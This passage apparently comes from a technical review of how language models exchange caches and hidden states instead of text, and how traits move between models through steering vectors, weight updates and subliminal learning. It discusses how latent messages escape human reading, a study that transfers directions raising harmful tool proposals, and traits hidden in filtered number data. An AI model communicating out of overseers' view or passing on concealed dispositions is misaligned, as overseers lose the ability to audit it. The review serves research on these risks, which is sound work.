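| The other model's, through the largest adapters | 3.056 | 3.076 |

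The first receiver has a perplexity of about 140 with the other model's raw cache, compared with about 22 with its own. Linear maps eliminate this increase, but they need a shared space at least eight times as wide as the caches.

The receiver builds its own cache by reading the text, so using that cache as the baseline amounts to a comparison with perfect text communication, in which the sender forwards everything it has read. The largest adapters do slightly better than this baseline, but that doesn't show that the sender contributed anything the text lacked. In related tests, Dery and colleagues translated a model's cache into the shared space and back to the same model, and its predictions also improved. The adapters are themselves networks, with 645 million parameters in total here, and seem to do some extra processing. Mai and colleagues exposed the same problem with their self-stitch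 control.

Dery and colleagues didn't test whether the models solve problems together or measure whether the transfers save time. Each transfer uses two adapters, each typically about a quarter of its model's size, so the saving over rereading the text may be modest.

Their best evidence that the models really share a space comes from adding a fourth model to a pool of three. They trained the new model's adapters using only two of the original models, and translation to and from the third still worked, with slightly higher losses.

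The shared space can also carry instructions. A *soft prompt* is a short series of vectors, found by training, that affects a model much as a written instruction would. Dery and colleagues trained soft prompts to imitate 200 hidden instructions on one model, translated the prompts' caches, and used them on a second model trained from a different seed. With adapters trained on about 5,800 similar cases, the translated prompts worked nearly as well as prompts trained directly on the second model. The effect lasts only while the prompt is in the model's context.

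### StateBridge

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. The sender writes its message as usual. StateBridge then converts the last-layer hidden states of the final 64 tokens into vectors that resemble input embeddings, and puts these in front of the receiver's prompt in place of the tokens themselves.

Let the rows of $S$ be the 64 hidden states and the rows of $R$ the ordinary embeddings of the same 64 tokens. StateBridge subtracts the mean from each set and *whitens* it, which evens out the spread in all directions and gives $S_w$ and $R_w$. A Procrustes fit then gives the orthogonal map $Q$ from $S_w$ to $R_w$. Finally, the method gives the result the spread and mean of the real embeddings:

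$$\tilde S = S_w\,Q\,\Sigma_R^{1/2} + \mu_R .$$

Here $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance matrix of $R$ (with a small constant added for stability) and $\mu_R$ is the mean of $R$. The method then scales each vector to the average length of a vocabulary embedding, because hidden states in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times longer than embeddings. It also moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest vocabulary embedding.

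Peng and colleagues tested a chain of four agents that plan, criticise, refine and answer. The table gives average scores on benchmarks covering mathematics, exam questions and programming, with five benchmarks for the first two models and eight for the others. LatentMAS is an earlier method that sends caches.

| Model | One agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
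| OLMo3-7B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |

StateBridge beat text in 21 of 26 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. Some of the margins come from very few problems. The two competition mathematics sets have 30 problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points on either is one more problem solved.

Peng and colleagues attribute the gains to information that the tokens don't carry, such as the sender's confidence and the alternatives it considered. Their equations give reason to doubt this. If the vectors of three tokens lie in a plane but not on one line, whitening turns the triangle they form into an equilateral one of a fixed size. $S_w$ and $R_w$ are therefore the same triangle in different positions, and $Q$ can map one exactly onto the other. Undoing the whitening then returns $R$, the ordinary embeddings of the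 three tokens.

The same thing happens with 64 distinct tokens in a space of several thousand dimensions, apart from the small effect of the added constant. If StateBridge fits a new map to each message, as the equations imply, the receiver gets something close to the last 64 tokens of the text. Peng and colleagues raise a similar objection to an unconstrained linear map, which they show can just reproduce the token embeddings. They tested a prefix of random noise, which lowered the average on Qwen3-4B to 48.8, but a prefix made of the 64 plain embeddings would be a more useful control. Without it, the gains could come from giving the receiver a short extract instead of the whole message.

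StateBridge also saves less computation than the other systems, because the sender still has to generate the whole message. Peng and colleagues calculate that fitting the map takes less computation than generating a typical message, but they report no running times. In each test, all four agents are copies of one model, and the map connects that model's last layer to its own input. The results therefore don't show that states can pass between separately trained models, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work.

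### Dense cache alignment

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, first tested how much of a cache the receiver needs by sending partly erased caches from Qwen3-4B to a copy of itself. Qwen3-4B's cache has 288 groups of keys and values, eight for each of the model's 36 layers. When the receiver could also read the question, it scored 88.3% on grade-school mathematics problems with ten groups, compared with 91.7% with the full cache. Ten random groups worked equally well. When the receiver couldn't read the question, accuracy stayed low with 150 groups and reached 83.4% with 250, compared with 88.0% with the full cache.

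A test in which the receiver already has the question is a poor measure of how much information the cache carries, so it is better to hide the question from the receiver.

To connect different models, Chen and colleagues pair each layer of the receiver with a layer at about the same relative depth in the sender. If the sender has 40 layers and the receiver 20, the receiver's layer 5 gets its cache from the sender's layer 10. Transformers of this kind mark a token's position by rotating its key, so the method first undoes the sender's rotation. One small multilayer perceptron then converts each group's keys, and another converts its values. A trained weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each group counts. Finally, the method applies the receiver's rotation. Training first matches the receiver's cache directly and then uses the task loss, the order that also worked best for stitches.

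They trained adapters for all six directions between the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and one from Mistral-7B, another developer's model, to Qwen3-4B. The table shows three of these seven. GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems and MATH-500 has competition problems, while MMLU-Redux has general exam questions and MedQA has medical ones. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives the estimated computation per question in trillions of operations.

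| Sender → receiver | Message | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | MedQA | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | none | 82.4 | 44.2 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 9.2 |
| | text | 89.4 | 63.2 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 33.9 |
| | cache | 91.8 | 83.4 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 8.0 |
| | text, question hidden | 28.0 | 69.4 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 32.8 |
| | cache, question hidden | 91.4 | 81.6 | 77.1 | 64.6 | 6.6 |
| 4B → 14B | none | 83.7 | 46.4 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 31.2 |
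| | text | 92.3 | 77.8 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 56.2 |
| | cache | 93.9 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 21.5 |
| | text, question hidden | 56.8 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 27.7 | 60.8 |
| | cache, question hidden | 82.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 53.3 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-7B → 4B | text | 72.3 | 46.2 | 66.0 | 54.2 | 15.2 |
| | cache | 90.4 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 | 7.6 |

A lot of information can pass between models. In the rows with the question hidden, Qwen3-4B answers 77.1% of the general exam questions correctly from the cache alone, so the cache must have carried both the questions and their answer options. Cache-to-Cache, which assumes that the receiver has also read the input, scored 3% or less on both mathematics tests with the question hidden.

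The text results with the question hidden are a weak baseline, though, because a sender could copy the question into its message with almost no overhead. A fairer comparison is between the cache without the question and text with the question. The cache then does better on mathematics and slightly worse on exam questions when sent from 8B to 4B, and worse on all four benchmarks when sent from 4B to 14B.

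When the receiver can read the question, sending caches gives higher accuracy than sending text on the benchmarks whose training questions Chen and colleagues also used to train the adapters. These gains may have little to do with the sender. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B rises from 44.2% to 83.4% with a cache from the 8B model, 82.6% with one from the 14B model, and 79.6% with one from Mistral-7B. Text from Mistral-7B raises it only to 46.2%. If the improvement came from the sender's knowledge, it should vary more with the sender. More likely, the adapter has learned to put the receiver in a state that helps it solve such problems, as a soft prompt would. Training an adapter from the receiver to itself would test this. On exams outside the training tasks, text did better than caches in all six Qwen3 sender-receiver directions on MMLU-Redux and in five of six on MedQA.

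A test with three agents has the same problem. Two senders each read one of the documents needed to answer a question, without seeing the question, and the receiver had to combine their caches. With 8B senders and a 4B receiver, the receiver gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% when it got the documents as text from the two agents. But a single model that read the question and every document scored only 35.9%. Since that model had all the evidence, the caches' higher score can't come from extra information. It probably comes from the 5,000 steps of training on this type of question that only the adapter received.

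Sending a cache takes much less computation than sending text in these tests. With the question visible, the estimates for the six Qwen3 directions are 23% to 38% of those for text, mainly because the sender doesn't write anything. These estimates leave out the adapter's computation and the transfer of the message. A cache message takes up 27 to 30 megabytes, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for a written one. Each new pair of models also needs its own adapter.

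Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, which come from a single developer and so may share training data and methods. Only the Mistral-to-Qwen pair crosses between developers. These two models split text into tokens differently, so Chen and colleagues matched their caches at the points where tokens from both end on the same character. With the question visible, the translated cache beat text on all six benchmarks. With the question hidden, it beat text on the three with training tasks but lost on the three without, even though the text had left out the question. This suggests that much of what passes between these two families is specific to the trained tasks.

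### Can people read the messages?

When agents communicate in text, they leave a record that people can use to find errors or check for misconduct. Liu describes latent messages as opaque vectors that people can interpret only with additional tools, and considers this one of the approach's main drawbacks. Liu considers text the better choice wherever people need to oversee the system, and sees researchers converging on a compromise in which agents exchange internal states for intermediate steps and use text for final answers and justifications.

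Some methods leave a fuller record of the exchange than others. With StateBridge, the sender still generates its message as text, so the operator can log it, although the log doesn't show exactly what the receiver got. With dense cache alignment, the sender generates no text. The operator can save what the sender read and what the receiver wrote, but there is no readable message between them.

One possible way to check a message is to have the receiver restate it. Peng and colleagues tried this with a plan for diagnosing a patient. Given only the converted states of the plan's last 16 tokens, the receiver named the right syndrome and listed symptoms that those tokens didn't mention. One was koilonychia, the medical term for spoon-shaped nails, where the plan had only "flat nails". Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the states carry more than the tokens. But the 16 tokens included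 the name of the syndrome, and koilonychia is a textbook feature of it, so the receiver could have produced the term from what it learned in training. This is a serious weakness for checking messages, because a fluent restatement can mix what the sender passed on with what the receiver had already learned, and the reader can't tell which is which.

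## Can a behavioural trait be moved between unrelated models by translation?

The caches and vectors that agents exchange are messages, which affect a model only while they remain in its context. A *trait*, such as a habit of refusing certain requests or a fondness for owls, persists in the model and shows in its answers to unrelated inputs. To give a model a trait, one has to change its weights or intervene every time it runs. If the intervention always adds the same vector to a layer's output, one can make it a permanent weight change by adding that vector to the layer's bias, the constants the layer already adds to its output.

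### What a stitched network inherits

The receiver's layers produce a stitched network's answer, so the sender's traits survive only if they affect what crosses the joint.

The sender's blind spots are the most certain to survive translation, as the poor results with CLIP as the sender suggested. A stitch trained to imitate the receiver tends to remove anything the sender adds. Mai and colleagues point out that if the stitch reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly, the hybrid would behave like the self-stitched receiver, leaving little room for the sender to contribute. They suggest this is one reason a more expressive stitch, which could also move information between image positions, often did worse than a small perceptron (for example, 67.3% against 71.8% for DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 22).

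The only strengths known to survive translation are modest gains in accuracy over self-stitched controls. Mai and colleagues think that DINOv2 contributes a good grasp of visual structure and SigLIP2 a better grasp of meaning, but accuracy scores can't confirm that. There is less evidence about biases. Smith and colleagues stitched colour-only networks to receivers that had learned shapes, and the hybrids sorted patches by colour. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues built a hybrid that resisted adversarial images better than either of its parents, so a hybrid's behaviour need not come from the sender. These were all image classifiers, and the experiments don't show whether a language model's preferences or refusals would survive stitching.

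### Translating a direction

Some behaviours correspond to a direction in a model's latent space. Researchers typically find this direction by averaging the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. The result is a *steering vector* $v$. Adding $v$ to the activations while the model runs makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting $v$ makes it less likely.

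Suppose an affine map $y = Wx + b$ converts the sender's activations into the receiver's. Adding $v$ in the sender then gives

$$W(x+v)+b=(Wx+b)+Wv,$$

so the matching intervention in the receiver is to add $Wv$. The offset $b$ drops out because a direction is a difference between two points. If $W$ is a quarter turn and $b=(3,1)$, the direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$. Translating it as if it were an activation would give $(3,2)$, which mostly reflects the distance between the two spaces.

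This algebra does not guarantee that the trait will transfer. A map fitted on ordinary inputs can mistranslate $v$ if those inputs barely vary in that direction. Even with a correct map, the receiver's later layers may not respond to $Wv$ the way the sender's respond to $v$. And if the map is nonlinear, the shift it produces depends on the starting point $x$, so $v$ has no single translated direction.

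Chen and colleagues, who stitched small language models to larger ones of the same family, tried this with vectors that make Gemma-2 answer in another language. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of parallel texts, translated it between the 2B and 9B models without the offset, and tested it on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The translated vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, while for others they did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

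In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps to carry safety interventions from smaller to larger models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works for harmful actions, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They looked for the direction in a small model's activations that best tracked how often it proposed such actions through its software tools. They then used only harmless inputs to fit a linear map to a larger model of the same family. The table gives the change in the larger model's rate of unsafe proposals, in percentage points. The model had instructions to refuse unethical requests when they added a direction, but not when they subtracted one.

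| Sender → receiver | Translated direction added | Receiver's own direction added | Translated direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, so the translated directions had real effects. But a random direction is a weak control, because real activations probably vary little along it. A direction computed from shuffled labels raised the 70B Llama's rate by 46.5 points, more than the translated direction did. The increase in that model is therefore poor evidence that the map carried a specific disposition to act harmfully. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because AI judges decided what counted as unsafe, and estimates of the reduction in the 70B Llama ranged from 12 to 39 points depending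 on the judge.

In both studies, the sender and receiver models came from the same family, so neither shows that a direction can be transferred between unrelated models. Bonás and colleagues also needed full access to the receiver to fit the map and to choose how strongly to apply the direction.

### Translating a weight update

Fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. The set of these changes for all layers is a *task vector*. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta x$. Suppose a matrix $P$ converts the sender's inputs at this layer into the receiver's, $x'=Px$, and a matrix $Q$ does the same for the outputs. The receiver's output should then change by $Q\Delta x$. Since $x=P^{-1}x'$,

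$$Q\Delta x = Q\,\Delta\,P^{-1}x',\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta' = Q\,\Delta\,P^{-1}.$$

The translated update $\Delta'$ converts the receiver's input into the sender's coordinates, applies the original update $\Delta$, and converts the result into the receiver's coordinates. For example, suppose $\Delta$ adds half of the first input to the second output. If the receiver's two inputs are in the opposite order but its outputs are in the same order, $\Delta'$ adds half of the *second* input to the second output, whereas an unchanged copy of $\Delta$ would use the wrong input.

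Unlike with directions, an offset in the input map doesn't cancel here. If $x'=Px+p$, the receiver's bias must also change by $-Q\Delta P^{-1}p$.

The rule also covers *LoRA adapters*, which fine-tune a model by adding a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta=UV^\top$, to frozen weights. The translated update, $(QU)(V^\top P^{-1})$, is also a product of two thin matrices, so the adapter stays small.

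The derivation requires $P$ to have an inverse. If the receiver is narrower than the sender, different sender inputs map to the same receiver input, so the translated update has the same effect on all of them. If the receiver is wider, the sender's input can still be recovered, but the update doesn't depend on whatever the receiver encodes in its extra dimensions. Even when $P$ has an inverse, the inverse can amplify errors. If $P$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, $P^{-1}$ enlarges it a hundredfold, along with any error in the fit.

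Differences in layer structure are harder to handle. The rule assumes that each sender layer has a counterpart in the receiver that turns matching inputs into matching outputs. A 24-layer model and a 36-layer model may divide the computation so differently that no such counterparts exist. The nonlinear steps between layers also cause errors, because a function that acts on each coordinate separately doesn't generally commute with a rotation. These errors can build up, since every updated layer changes the inputs of the next.

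### Tests of moved updates

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, avoid the unstable inverse by fitting $P$ and $Q$ as orthogonal maps. The transpose of $P$ then serves as its inverse, or as the nearest equivalent to one if the widths differ. They fine-tuned one vision transformer on eight image tasks, including satellite photographs, house numbers and car models, and moved each update into a wider model pretrained on a different image collection. The table shows the wider model's average accuracy for different numbers of batches of example inputs used to fit the maps.

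| Update added to the wider model | One batch | Two batches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Sender's update, padded to size | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Translated with unconstrained maps | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Same, with a penalty for stability | 57.7 | 59.6 |
| Translated with orthogonal maps | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Receiver's own fine-tuning | 90.4 | 90.4 |

The unconstrained maps did serious damage, as expected from an unstable inverse. The orthogonal maps helped, but with two batches they recovered only about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning the wider model. They raised accuracy from 39% to 59% on house numbers and from 51% to 64% on satellite images, but by less than half a percentage point on car models, where fine-tuning itself adds only three points.

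Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, start from how training produces an update. With plain gradient descent, $\Delta$ is a sum of products of two vectors, the layer's input $x$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output:

$$\Delta=-\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t x_t^\top,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$. They therefore fit the output map to gradients, whereas Rinaldi and colleagues fit it to activations. Gradients transform differently. If outputs convert by $Q$, gradients convert by $Q^{-\top}$, the transpose of the inverse, and the update that training would have produced in the receiver's coordinates is $Q^{-\top}\Delta P^\top$. In general this differs from $Q\Delta P^{-1}$, which reproduces the update's effect. The two formulas agree when $P$ and $Q$ are orthogonal, which is another reason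 to prefer such maps. Son and colleagues report that their method consistently beats earlier ones on vision and language tasks and substantially narrows the gap to direct fine-tuning. It does require computing the task's loss on some example inputs.

*Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) describes moving weight updates between vision transformers with different pretraining. Updates confined to the attention embedding layers or to LoRA matrices transferred better than updates to all the weights.

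These scores all measure skill at a task. They suggest that part of what a model learned can transfer to a related model trained separately, but a behavioural trait, such as a preference or a tendency to refuse requests, could transfer better or worse.

### A trait that passes without a map

Traits can also pass between models through training data, without a translator. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

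Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same model. They explain this by the shared starting weights, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces this squared difference moves the student's weights by $\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta$ (up to a constant factor). Then

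$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and this guarantee disappears.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector's direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the model, such as raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer either.

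Whether students acquire a preference is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher loves owls, the student might pick up only the concept "owl" and name it whenever someone asks about animals. Blank and colleagues note that a student with the cat trait never names cats as its *least* favourite animal, which suggests a real preference, although few models would name cats anyway.

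### Why translation can succeed where subliminal learning fails

Two unrelated models may arrange their inputs in similar ways, yet a trait can't pass between them through data. Different coordinates alone would not prevent the transfer. A copy of the teacher's base model with its hidden units reordered would respond to training data in the same way, so it should learn the trait just as well.

Blank and colleagues offer a better explanation. Steering a model towards cats makes it write about cats, which any language model would recognise, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as small changes in how likely it is to output certain numbers. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves the side effects.

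Suppose that steering one model towards owls makes it write 087 more often, but another model links 087 to tractors and 412 to owls. Training the second model on the first one's numbers would then push it towards tractors, if anywhere. The filtered numbers mostly carry associations like these, which the two models don't share. A translator fitted on ordinary text avoids this problem because it relies on similarities in how the two models represent sentences about owls.

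Blank and colleagues tested part of this question with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which come from different developers. Steering a model towards a trait generally made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had written under that trait. But steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The same barrier applies to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that was trained to count letters in words and reached 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

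### Later results across base models

The barrier is not absolute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of small experiments with Pythia and OLMo models that differ in controlled ways. The researchers trained teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on filtered numbers that the teachers generated. The table gives the share of students that became more likely than every control student to name the animal. For those students only, the last two columns give the gain over the matched control in percentage points.

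| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | | | |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| *OLMo* | | | |
| Everything | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Starting weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
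| Training text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| *Different models* | | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance can't explain these results. For the Pythia models that shared neither property, 5,010 students beat every control, while shuffling the results produced more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. So transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. But transfer between different models is usually tiny, and a study with only a few runs could easily miss it. The strongest cases with Pythia also tended to follow long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

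The side effects of a trait may therefore overlap somewhat between models. One possible source of this overlap is how often particular numbers appear. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so number frequencies may not explain the transfer in those models.

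Transfer is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In this setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some of them from different developers. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models among the small Pythia variants they compared.

This kind of transfer needs no translator because the models share a vocabulary. Both models assign a probability to the word "bear", so the teacher's preference can be passed on directly through that probability, even if the training text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's most likely tokens and left out animal names, almost none of the preference passed from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one.
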